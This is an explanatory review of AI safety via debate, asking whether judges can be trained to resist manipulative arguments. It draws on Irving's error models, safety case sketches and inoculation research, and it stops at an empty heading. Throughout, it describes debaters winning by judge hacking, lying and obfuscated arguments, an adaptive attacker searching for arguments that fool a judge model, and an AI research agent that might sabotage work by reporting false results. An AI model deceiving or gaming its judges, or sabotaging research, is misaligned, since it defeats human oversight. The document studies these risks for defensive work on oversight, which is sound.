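# Training debate judges to resist manipulative arguments

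## Debate, its judges and the case for training them

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, often a person who knows less than either of them, decides which side is right. Developers then use the verdicts to train the debaters. If a false answer can win through flattery, jargon or a well-hidden fallacy, the training will teach the systems to use these tactics. Researchers have therefore asked whether judges can learn to resist such arguments. Psychologists have long worked on similar problems, such as countering misinformation and teaching critical thinking, and their methods are the obvious ones to try.

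### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

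In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, the judge picks Bali. Bob might then receive a reward of +1 and Alice −1, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts both systems so that winning moves become more likely and losing ones less likely. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, because it has learned to choose answers that tend to survive attack.

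The exchange can stay short because it follows a single line of argument. A full comparison would cover beaches, flight prices and the Alaskan winter, but if Alice is a strong debater and the passport was the best objection she could find, that is some evidence that no better objection exists. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can make only quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle questions in the class NP when a single system presents an answer with its evidence. If the same judge watches perfect players debate, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. The analogy treats the judge as never making a mistake, a simplification that Irving and colleagues acknowledged.

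### Why the truth has to look better to the judge

The debater the judge picks gets the reward, whether or not the verdict is right. The proposal therefore depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

If one fact in the holiday example changes, so that the trip is in three weeks and the expedited service takes six, Bob's reply is false, and Alice says so. If the judge believes her, Bob loses and becomes less likely to try it again. If the judge prefers Bob because he sounds surer of himself, the algorithm reinforces the falsehood and the confident tone, and penalizes Alice for a correct objection. Over many rounds, both systems drift towards whatever fools this judge. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right. The errors could also spread beyond the debates that people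 read. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. A model that learns from biased verdicts will probably reproduce the bias.

They worried in particular about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Their possible remedies included majority votes, extra weight for better judges, different instructions, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Their last suggestion was that people might judge better with training or practice.

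In 2018 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language. Developers can now train models this way, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) lists making judges harder to hack among the work still to do. Human judges have the same weakness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average, although *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more accurate after a debate than before it. Irving returned to the problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), where he treats training judges as part of designing a debate protocol.

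### What Irving and Askell asked

A year after the original proposal, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that nobody knew whether people were good enough judges and that only experiments could settle the question. They thought of debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who gives way when a debater exposes the bias may end up less biased, while one who accepts any argument that confirms a prejudice will hear more and more such arguments. This suggests a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails, though they called the threshold an intuition and allowed that it might differ widely between questions. If they are roughly right, a modest gain from training could make a large difference for a judge just below the threshold and very little for one far below it.

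They put seven questions to social scientists. Four concern the individual judge:

- How well does a person picked at random judge without any training?
- Can one tell good judges from bad ones, preferably without already knowing the right answers?
- Does skill at judging in one field carry over to others?
- Can training make people better judges, and which methods work best?

The other three are about which questions people answer well, which restrictions on debaters make judging easier, and how judges might work together. For the training question, Irving and Askell suggested practice, debiasing, peer review, expert panels, tournaments and argument mapping, in which students draw an argument as a diagram of premises and conclusions. They did not suggest inoculation, which comes from research on persuasion.

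Much of Irving and Askell's optimism came from forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's study of predictions about world events, some amateurs outperformed many professional forecasters for years. Brief training in probability also improved forecasts, and the improvement was still present one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped to find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. The comparison seems weakest for manipulation, because a debater that learns from a judge's verdicts will change its arguments when the judge changes, whereas an election does not change because a forecaster has improved.

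Irving and Askell saw that this makes experiments hard to interpret. If debaters are picked at random, honesty might win only because none of them has practised lying. Human debaters may also lie badly because they are reluctant to lie, and an AI system may not share that reluctance. Experimenters therefore have to train the debaters before measuring the judge, and even then the debaters may have missed a better dishonest strategy.

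### Manipulation, mistakes and honest persuasion

A manipulative argument sways the judge by something other than the support it gives its conclusion. Suppose a debate is about whether a passport will arrive in time, and Bob tells the judge that seasoned travellers never fuss about paperwork. He is appealing to the judge's wish to be a seasoned traveller, and his remark isn't evidence about when the passport will arrive.

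Learning to spot rhetorical tricks would not help a judge catch an honest mistake. Bob may say that the expedited service takes two weeks because it did last year, before the passport office fell behind. His argument would answer Alice's objection if the premise were still true, so the judge needs a correction from Alice or a look at the current waiting times. A true argument can also be as persuasive as a trick. Alice might tell the judge, "You will be standing at the check-in desk without a passport." The judge has good reason to be moved by this vivid image, since the passport will not be there. Alice would lose the debate if training had taught the judge to distrust vividness.

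Debaters can also manipulate judges when arguing for the truth. Liu and colleagues gave the same rhetorical styles sometimes to the debater accusing the real culprit in a detective story and sometimes to the one accusing an innocent suspect, to separate the effect of the style from the merits of the case.

Some arguments are borderline cases of manipulation. The *Cognitive Science* agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes early human experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous wording or with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to find. An obfuscated argument only appears to support its conclusion, so it counts as manipulative under the definition above. But a judge trained only with warnings about flattery and jargon would be no better prepared for it.

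### Three kinds of training

Inoculation exposes people to a weakened manipulative argument and its refutation before they meet full-strength ones. It is the best-studied form of prebunking, which includes any warning or refutation given before exposure. A judge might see a short, clumsy appeal to false expertise, with an explanation of why it proves nothing, before judging debates.

Instruction in argument evaluation teaches people to identify an argument's conclusion and premises and to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. It includes argument mapping and courses on common fallacies.

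In feedback training, people judge one case after another and learn each time whether the verdict was right. That requires cases with known answers, but debate is meant to settle questions where nobody has an independent answer. Irving and Askell proposed starting in fields where the experimenter knows the truth and the judge does not. What judges learn there must then carry over to harder questions, so Irving and Askell's question about transfer is especially important for feedback training.

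### Average error and the worst case

Average error is how often a judge is wrong over a stated distribution of questions and arguments. Worst-case susceptibility is how often the judge is wrong when an opponent picks the most misleading argument it can find. Training can lower average error without changing worst-case susceptibility.

How much training appears to help a judge depends heavily on the test arguments. A fixed attack set consists of manipulative arguments written without regard to the judge's training and left unchanged afterwards. An adaptive attacker changes its arguments after learning how the trained judge responds. For example, a judge might err on 30 of 100 arguments in a fixed set, 15 because of appeals to status and 15 because of invented statistics. If a course on appeals to status eliminates the first kind of error, the judge's error rate on this set halves. But an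 adaptive attacker would switch entirely to invented statistics, and against that attacker the course may have achieved nothing. Even a test with an adaptive attacker gives only a lower bound on worst-case susceptibility, because a more capable attacker might find more effective arguments.

The one experiment in the 2018 paper, which used a small neural network as the judge, shows how a judge's errors change when someone searches for them. Irving and colleagues trained the network to recognise handwritten digits from six lit pixels chosen at random, and it named 59.4% correctly. They then froze the network and had two players, one honest and one lying, debate in front of it. Both players could see the whole image, and each committed to a digit and revealed three pixels, chosen by trying out thousands of continuations against the judge. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar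 did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, that fell to 74.4%, with the same judge and number of pixels.

Debate helped this judge a great deal, but its remaining errors followed a pattern. On random pixels, its errors were scattered fairly widely over the digits, while in debate the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. Liars could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only lit pixels, which kept the honest player from showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. More training on random pixels might well have raised the 59.4% accuracy without making those lies less effective.

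### Discernment and response bias

A judge can also believe fewer falsehoods after training without getting better at spotting them, if it simply rejects more claims of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates discernment from response bias. Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and response bias is a tendency to accept or reject claims whether or not they are true. *Can we trust the judge?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using the theory to model the judges of AI debates.

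The usual measure of discernment, d′ ("d-prime"), compares the share of true claims a judge accepts, H, with the share of false claims the judge accepts, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A judge who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of zero. The usual measure of response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative for a judge who leans towards accepting.

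Take a judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones before training, and 65% and 45% afterwards.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80% | 65% |
| False claims accepted | 60% | 45% |
| Correct verdicts if half the claims are true | 60% | 60% |
| Discernment, d′ | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 | 0.39 − (−0.13) = 0.51 |
| Response bias, c | −0.55 | −0.13 |

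This judge's belief in both true and false claims fell by 15 percentage points. It became more distrustful but no better at telling the two apart, since its share of correct verdicts on an even mixture did not change and d′ fell slightly. An experimenter who tested it only on false claims would report a success.

That kind of distrust helps even less in a debate, because the judge must choose one side and cannot reject both. Under the standard model, a judge with no preference for either position who chooses between one true and one false claim is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the judge in the table, this probability is about 66% before training and 64% after.

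## What a training gain is worth when the opponent picks the arguments

Training can lower a judge's average error, but the debaters' choice of questions and arguments determines how much of that improvement carries over to a debate.

### Few errors, in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving models the human judge as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. A debate is a shortcut for a much longer computation, M, which would follow every line of argument to its end and ask a human a question there. If the human answers are bad enough, M gives a wrong answer, and so does a debate that imitates it perfectly.

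Random errors do little damage, since M can ask again. If each of seven people independently has a 30% chance of getting a question wrong, a majority vote is wrong only 12.6% of the time. But if the question plays on a common bias, so that each person has a 90% chance of getting it wrong, the majority is wrong 99.7% of the time. Asking more people then makes a wrong majority more likely, so M would have to reach its conclusion through different questions.

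Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of M. He suggests a more modest starting point, which is to assume that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ:

Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, when x comes from μ

Nobody has to know where the errors are. If developers know that people misjudge a certain kind of question, they may be able to handle those questions separately. In these terms, a training course that lowers a judge's average error over μ lowers ε.

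### Natural and induced distributions

The assumption means little until someone specifies the distribution μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally face, or the induced distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving stresses that the two could be very different.

If people get 10,000 wrong out of a million questions that come up equally often in ordinary life, their error rate ε is 1%. If the debaters learn to steer every disagreement towards one of those 10,000 questions, the judge is wrong every time, even though the judge has not changed. Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions is not enough for safety.

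If the debaters make no question more than k times as common as it is under μ, the judge's error rate in debates is at most kε. With ε at 1% and k at 10, the judge is wrong at most 10% of the time. With k at 100, the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the error rate. Training that cuts ε from 5% to 1% is therefore worth a good deal if the debaters can shift the questions only a little, but possibly nothing if they can shift them a lot.

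There is reason to expect a large shift, because debaters are rewarded for winning. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar prediction about AI agents that do safety research, which is that optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that the agents will make errors unlike human ones, so a reviewer's experience with human colleagues would be a poor guide. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports measurements of judge hacking in models trained directly against an AI judge.

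Irving points out that the induced distribution has an advantage because developers can observe it in the trained debaters' behaviour. They may have no such record of the natural one. So they could collect the questions that come up in real debates and test the judge on those, at least where they know the answers. But if they then retrain the judge, they will have to measure ε again, because the debaters will have a reason to look for other questions.

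### A protocol that allows for mistakes

Irving's own remedy is to change the protocol. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever the human answers a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any other. If both sides play perfectly, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds with errors on up to that fraction of questions, wherever Bob puts them.

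Under this "Bob rejection" rule, reducing average error would help even against an adversary. A smaller ε means Bob can rewrite fewer answers, so more of Alice's true claims can survive. The rule still depends on the right choice of μ. A reader of the post objected that if μ covers a very broad range of questions, Bob's allowance might be large enough to cover every question relevant to a particular debate, and Alice would lose even when she was right. Irving is also less confident about what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

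### Illustration: four techniques

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge faces four manipulation techniques, some more often than others, and a training course halves the success rate of the two most common.

| Technique | Share of arguments | Fools the judge before training | Fools the judge after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to status | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Jargon | 30% | 30% | 15% |
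| Invented statistics | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Ambiguous wording | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| **Average error** | | **35.5%** | **23%** |
| **Worst case** | | **45%** | **45%** |

The judge's average error rate before training is 0.4 × 40% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.1 × 45% = 35.5%. Testing the judge on this mixture before and after training would show that training had removed about a third of the errors. But a debater that always uses ambiguous wording would fool the judge as often as before.

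Ambiguous wording is the most effective technique but the rarest, so it hardly affects the average. Suppose a different course halved the success rate of ambiguous wording and changed nothing else. Average error would fall by only about two points, to 33.25%, but the worst case would fall from 45% to 40%, because appeals to status would become the attacker's best choice. An experimenter comparing the two courses by average error would pick the other course, which does nothing against an opponent who always uses the most effective technique.

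An attacker does not need to know these rates in advance. Suppose it starts with the mixture in the table and, after each round of debates, uses each technique in proportion to the number of wins it brought in the round before. The judge's error then develops as follows:

| Rounds of adaptation | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 23.0% |
| 1 | 36.4% | 26.5% |
| 2 | 37.3% | 30.7% |
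| 3 | 38.1% | 34.8% |
| 4 | 38.9% | 38.1% |

After four rounds, the gain has fallen from 12.5 points to less than one. A real learning algorithm might move faster or slower. An experimenter who let the attacker adapt for only one round would still have found a gain of about ten points, so even a test with some adaptation can make training look much better than it is.

### Illustration: searching for an argument that works

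Each rate in the first example is an average over many arguments of one type, and an attacker can also search within a type. Suppose training cuts the share of all manipulative arguments that fool the judge from 5% to 1%, and the attacker privately tests arguments on a good model of the judge until one works. If each argument works independently with probability p, the chance of finding at least one that works in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

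| Arguments tested | Before training (p = 5%) | After training (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Arguments that work are now a fifth as common, so the attacker needs about five times as many attempts to do as well as before. That might make a person writing each argument by hand give up, but it is a small obstacle for an AI system that can produce and test hundreds of arguments with little effort. The attacker may also have easy access to a model of the judge. If debaters train against a model of human verdicts, as the 2018 proposal suggested, they spend their whole training learning what persuades it.

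Assuming independence could make the estimate too high or too low. A hundred rewordings of one flattering remark will probably all work or all fail, so they may count for little more than one attempt. But an attacker that learns from near misses needs fewer attempts than one that picks arguments at random. The estimate also depends on how well the model matches the real judge. If half the arguments that fool the model fail on the real judge, the 63.4% falls to 31.7%.

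### When an average gain carries over

A training method that lowers the success rate of every technique also lowers the worst case, however the attacker mixes them. If the course in the first example had halved all four rates, the worst case would have fallen to 22.5%. Experimenters can check whether a method lowers every rate only for techniques they have thought of. A habit that applies to any argument, such as checking whether each premise is true, seems more likely to lower them all than a lesson on one technique, but experimenters would need to test it against techniques not used in the training.

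Training gains also persist when the attacker can't search much, either because it sees only a few verdicts or because a failed attempt could expose it. The average gain may even understate the benefit in such cases. In the second table, training lowered the success rate of a single random argument by four percentage points, but lowered that of an attacker with twenty attempts by 46 points.

### The honest debater's reply

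In both illustrations the judge sees the manipulative argument without a rebuttal. This is close to consultancy, a comparison condition in which one adviser argues for one answer unopposed. In a debate the honest side can reply, so the relevant error rate is the judge's after the best reply. The judge's job also changes to recognising a manipulation after the honest side has pointed it out.

In the holiday debate, Bob says the passport service "takes two weeks". He means two weeks from the day the office opens the application, but he lets the judge count from today. A judge might easily miss this. If Alice asks, "Two weeks from when?", the judge only has to see that the question matters. Teaching judges to follow up such an objection is probably easier than teaching them to find the ambiguity themselves.

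A good reply would also make the attacker's search much harder. Suppose Alice can expose nine out of ten of the arguments that would otherwise fool the trained judge. The share of arguments that work then drops from 1% to 0.1%. An attacker who tests each argument together with Alice's likely reply would succeed 9.5% of the time with 100 attempts and 39.4% of the time with 500.

Bob can make accusations too, and might call Alice's true and vivid description of the check-in desk an emotional trick. A judge who has learned to side with whoever complains of manipulation would be easier to fool than before, so training has to include both true and false accusations.

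Alice can help only if she sees something that the judge does not. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal asked whether a critic helps a weaker judge check an answer. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, the paper found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Even a very able debater may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. For example, an argument might have 10,000 steps, of which 20 are wrong, and any one of those errors would be enough to invalidate the conclusion. A debater with time to check 50 steps at random has less than a 10% chance of finding an error. She may be certain that the conclusion is false but have no error to show the judge.

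Beth Barnes (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, also describes the reverse situation, in which the honest debater presents a long, sound argument and the dishonest one claims that it contains enough flaws to fail but that nobody can locate them. The honest debater could answer that if the flaws were real, her opponent should have been able to find one. But she may believe this because of an intuition built from many past examples, which she cannot convey to the judge in a debate. In both situations, the judge hears a long argument and a claim that it contains flaws nobody can locate. Teaching judges to distrust all such arguments would shift their response bias without improving their discernment.

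### How much error a safety case can bear

In some uses of debate, a low rate of mistakes is acceptable. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. They only sketch one, and do not think current techniques are good enough to make it convincing.

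The sketch relies on people, or a model that imitates them, rewarding correct answers reliably enough on the questions they actually judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they need a limit only on systematic ones. They suggest trial debates in fields with known answers, such as mathematics, though accuracy there might not carry over to other questions. For those, one can check only for known biases. They don't say how low the error would have to be, and they expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

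If the training signal were perfect and the developers kept retraining the agent, its total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned agent, would grow only in proportion to √T. A persistent error rate adds a loss proportional to T. After 10,000 decisions, the loss per decision from retraining delays has fallen by a factor of 100, while the loss per decision from persistent errors has not changed. Better judges could reduce the loss from persistent errors if they are better on the questions that the agent's work raises.

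Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell where the judges fail, so they assume that every remaining error does the greatest possible harm. They then argue that a few harmful actions would not be enough for effective sabotage, because the agent works in an isolated data centre that the developers regularly reset. As an illustration, suppose that sabotage takes 40 bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets. If 5% of its actions are bad and go uncaught, it takes 50 bad actions on average, enough for sabotage. If better judging lowers the rate to 1%, it takes about ten. A patient attacker could overcome the same improvement in the second illustration, but it would make a large difference here because sabotage requires more than one successful argument.

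This reasoning fails if a single error can be disastrous, as Buhl and colleagues think will probably be the case for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They see some hope in the possibility that people make fewer errors when the consequences are more severe. But that pattern might not hold against a debater trained to find a judge's weak points, if the most harmful errors also earned the debater the most reward.

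### Testing the claims an adversary can reach

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, apply the problem to recursive debate, where the two sides break a claim into smaller claims and pursue only one of them at each step, until a human judges the last one. Carro and colleagues write that Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that what matters is robustness in the worst case among the claims an adversary can reach.

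An average would be the wrong measure because of how recursive debate is structured. Suppose a question breaks down into 100 small claims and a judge is right about 99 of them. If the dishonest debater can steer the discussion to the remaining one, the judge's record on the other 99 has no effect on the verdict. But an error on a claim that no line of argument leads to would be harmless, so a test does not have to cover everything a person might get wrong.

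Some of the claims a debater can reach may require knowledge the judge lacks. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) list biased judgement and the limits of human expertise as separate bottlenecks in supervising AI in *AI alignment is a human problem*. A course on manipulation might reduce a judge's bias but leave the judge unable to check a claim about, say, a drug's side effects. A debater that can choose the topic would then have a reason to move the debate toward such claims.

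Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that juries could reduce the danger, but they warn about biases that the jurors share. A larger panel does not help when most of its members make the same mistake, as in the example of the seven people above. Carro and colleagues saw this happen in panels of identical AI judges.

In their experiments, Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a fixed statement to defend. They acknowledge that their results therefore concern average robustness, since no debater could search for the claims that the judges found hardest. A worst-case test would start from the original question, let a dishonest debater try many ways of breaking it down, and record how often the judge errs on the most damaging claim the debater finds. To measure a training gain, the experimenter would have to repeat the search against the trained judge, because training may have changed which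 claim is most damaging.

Barnes and Christiano used a similar standard in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), before AI systems could take part. They had one expert debater honestly defend the correct answer and another defend a clearly worse one, and counted it as a negative result if they found a question on which a dishonest strategy reliably won. By that standard, one such strategy shows that a trained judge is still exploitable, even if training has reduced its errors on every other question.

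## Trials of inoculation and prebunking, and their reanalysis

Psychologists have tested inoculation on tens of thousands of people, mostly with headlines and social media posts. In the trials below, nobody replied to the misleading messages, and the writers of those messages never learned how trained participants reacted. The trials therefore measure average error on fixed sets of misleading messages. Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people more discerning or only more distrustful.

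### McGuire's theory

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He studied cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear them attacked, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth. He expected these beliefs to be fragile, because their holders had never had to defend them. McGuire thought that a weakened argument might prepare the mind much as the weakened virus in a vaccine prepares the body.

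Inoculation has four steps. People first learn that someone may attack their belief, which gives them a reason to prepare (McGuire called this step threat). They then read an opposing argument that is too weak to change their minds, followed by a refutation of it. Finally, over the following hours or days, they practise counterarguing by thinking up further replies of their own. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* gives an example from research on climate change. The researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about the climate, and supplied facts and arguments against the misleading claims. This partly protected the participants when they later read the misinformation at full strength.

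In the early experiments, McGuire and Papageorgis compared this treatment with simple reassurance. Some participants read arguments for a truism, while others read arguments against it and refutations of those arguments. Both groups later read an attack on the truism, and those who had read the refutations held on to their belief better. Komissarov's *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the idea to teaching people about AI. He expects students who have been fooled once by a chatbot's invented citation to be warier than students who have only heard that chatbots invent citations, but he has not tested this in a controlled trial.

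Later research supports the refutation more clearly than the other steps. In 2010, Banas and Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation and found that it protected people better than either supporting arguments or no treatment. But treatments that aroused more threat did not produce significantly more resistance. The evidence on counterarguing is no stronger. If practicing it matters, people should gain more from treatments that make them produce some of the counterarguments themselves. Komissarov says research on an online game showed this. But Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) pooled 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* and found that texts and graphics reduced belief in misinformation at least as much as games and videos, which they classed as active treatments.

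### Claims and techniques

McGuire's participants already held the belief that he wanted to protect. To protect a debate judge's belief in the same way, a trainer would have to know the right answer in advance, which would defeat the purpose of the debate. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the classic theory assumes people start with accurate beliefs, which is often untrue of controversial subjects. Such training would make a judge who starts with the wrong belief harder to correct.

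Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who work on online misinformation, inoculate people against techniques instead. For example, a lesson on false dilemmas shows how a speaker can hide a third option, and it applies equally to arguments about holidays and vaccines. The trainer doesn't need to know which side of a future debate is right. Roozenbeek and van der Linden hoped this would work as a "broad-spectrum vaccine".

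However, the use of a technique is only indirect evidence about whether a claim is true. People also defend true claims with emotional language, and a judge who notices it in both speeches still has to decide who is right. A trial that measures how well people recognise a technique may therefore be weak evidence of how well they would decide a debate.

### The Bad News game and the technique videos

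The best-known treatment is Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, stirring up hostility between groups, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. People have played the game more than a million times.

In Roozenbeek and van der Linden's first evaluation, in 2019, about 14,000 players volunteered to rate the reliability of five news items from 1 to 7, before and after the game. Ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true ones changed by at most 0.04. This standardised difference is Cohen's d, not the discernment measure d′. The evaluation had no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

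Basol and colleagues added a control group in 2020. They had 198 people rate 18 false and three true tweets before and after playing either Bad News or the puzzle game Tetris. Trust in the false tweets fell further among Bad News players, which Basol and colleagues took as evidence that the game helps people spot misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) noticed, in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, that Basol and colleagues did not report how trust in the true tweets had changed.

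Roozenbeek and colleagues turned to short videos in 2022. According to Komissarov, these lasted 90 seconds and showed weakened examples of emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. The researchers ran them as YouTube ads, which reached about 5.4 million users at roughly $0.05 a view. People who watched them were then better at identifying manipulative content. According to *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, researchers have repeatedly replicated the laboratory result for the video on emotional manipulation. Viewers in those experiments learned to judge how emotional a post is, not whether it is true.

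Newer games about vaccines have had mixed results. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* describes three randomised trials of the game Bad Vaxx, with a total of 2,326 participants. Players became better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content. They improved more when they played a character fighting misinformation than when they played one spreading it, so people don't seem to need to practise manipulation to recognise it. *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* compared a different game, Cranky Uncle, with a video about climate change. The trial found no clinically significant difference in vaccine attitudes, trust in institutions or discernment. An earlier study of Cranky Uncle in Uganda and Kenya found modest gains, but it only compared players' answers before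 and after the game.

### Protection against arguments the treatment did not contain

Inoculation research comes closest to testing an adaptive attacker when it compares attacks that the treatment refuted with attacks that it did not. Banas and Rains found that inoculation reduced attitude change equally well against both. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, conclude from this that a treatment need not anticipate the exact argument people will meet. Komissarov calls the effect "umbrella protection".

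The finding is encouraging, but in the classic design, the new arguments still attack the belief that the treatment defended. Someone who has just read two refutations of arguments against brushing their teeth may be more determined to keep believing in brushing, and would then resist a third argument whether it was good or bad. This resistance suited McGuire's purposes because the truisms he defended were true. In a debate judge, it would be stubbornness, and it would do harm whenever the judge's first opinion was wrong. The experimenters also chose the new arguments in advance, without searching for ones that still worked on inoculated people.

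Trials of technique inoculation often test new topics but not new techniques. The three false items in the first Bad News evaluation each used a technique from the game. Basol and colleagues used 18 false tweets, three for each of the game's six techniques. Such tests cannot show whether players also become harder to fool with techniques the game leaves out. Researchers could find out by teaching four of the six techniques and testing players on the other two.

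A game's measured effect can depend on the examples used to test it, even when they use the same manipulation techniques. In 2020, Roozenbeek and colleagues compiled two sets of tweets, each with one false tweet per technique and two true ones. Before the game, players gave the false tweets similar ratings, averaging 2.73 in the first set and 2.60 in the second. After the game, trust fell significantly in the first set but not in the second, so an experiment using only the first set would have overestimated the game's effect.

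### Decay and boosters

Banas and Rains found about as much resistance after a moderate delay as immediately after treatment, followed by a decline after two weeks. Lu and colleagues' estimates followed a similar pattern, though the differences were not statistically significant. Inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.37 standard deviations in studies that tested people immediately, by 0.43 after one week, and by 0.19 after two weeks or more. They suggest that the effect may be durable, but only three studies tested people after two weeks or more, too few to rule out that half the effect is lost by then.

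Reminders seem to make inoculation last longer. *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation*, by Maertens and colleagues, reports this result from five experiments that followed participants over time. If protection fades because people forget the lesson, a company that employs debate judges could repeat it before every session. Repeating the lesson would not help, though, against an opponent who had learned to get around it.

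### The 2023 meta-analysis

Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 42 studies with 42,530 participants. They analyzed belief in misinformation, belief in real information and discernment separately, which most of the earlier trials had not done. They also estimated how the results would change if journals had failed to publish disappointing studies. To do this, they checked the published results for a lopsided pattern and added hypothetical studies until the pattern was balanced.

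| Outcome | Studies | Effect (d) | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in misinformation | 31 | −0.36 | −0.14 |
| Belief in real information | 26 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Discernment | 12 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The correction removes most of the first two effects, a decrease in belief in misinformation and an increase in belief in real information, and neither corrected estimate was significant. For discernment, the method found no missing studies. An effect of 0.20 is small and means that the average treated person would do better than about 58% of untreated people.

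The gain in belief in real information also came almost entirely from inoculation against particular claims, which raised it by 0.40. Inoculation against techniques raised it by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. A likely reason is that a text refuting a false claim usually supplies the true facts as well. The gain reached 0.57 on climate change, where such texts often explain how much scientists agree. Debate judges would mostly have to rely on technique lessons, because nobody can give them the facts on a question that is still open.

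The discernment result matters most for debate, but its evidence base is narrow. The 12 studies come from five articles, all co-authored by van der Linden. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between his team's results and those of other researchers, but they could make this comparison only for outcomes other than discernment. For health misinformation alone, they had two studies of discernment, with a non-significant effect of 0.06.

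They measured discernment by subtracting people's average rating of misinformation from their average rating of real information. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, object that this difference still mixes discernment with response bias. Suppose a person trusts a famous true story completely and an obscure false one a little. If the person becomes more suspicious of everything doubtful, their rating of the false story will fall while their rating of the true one stays the same. The difference will grow even though the person has not become better at telling true from false.

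### Discernment or distrust

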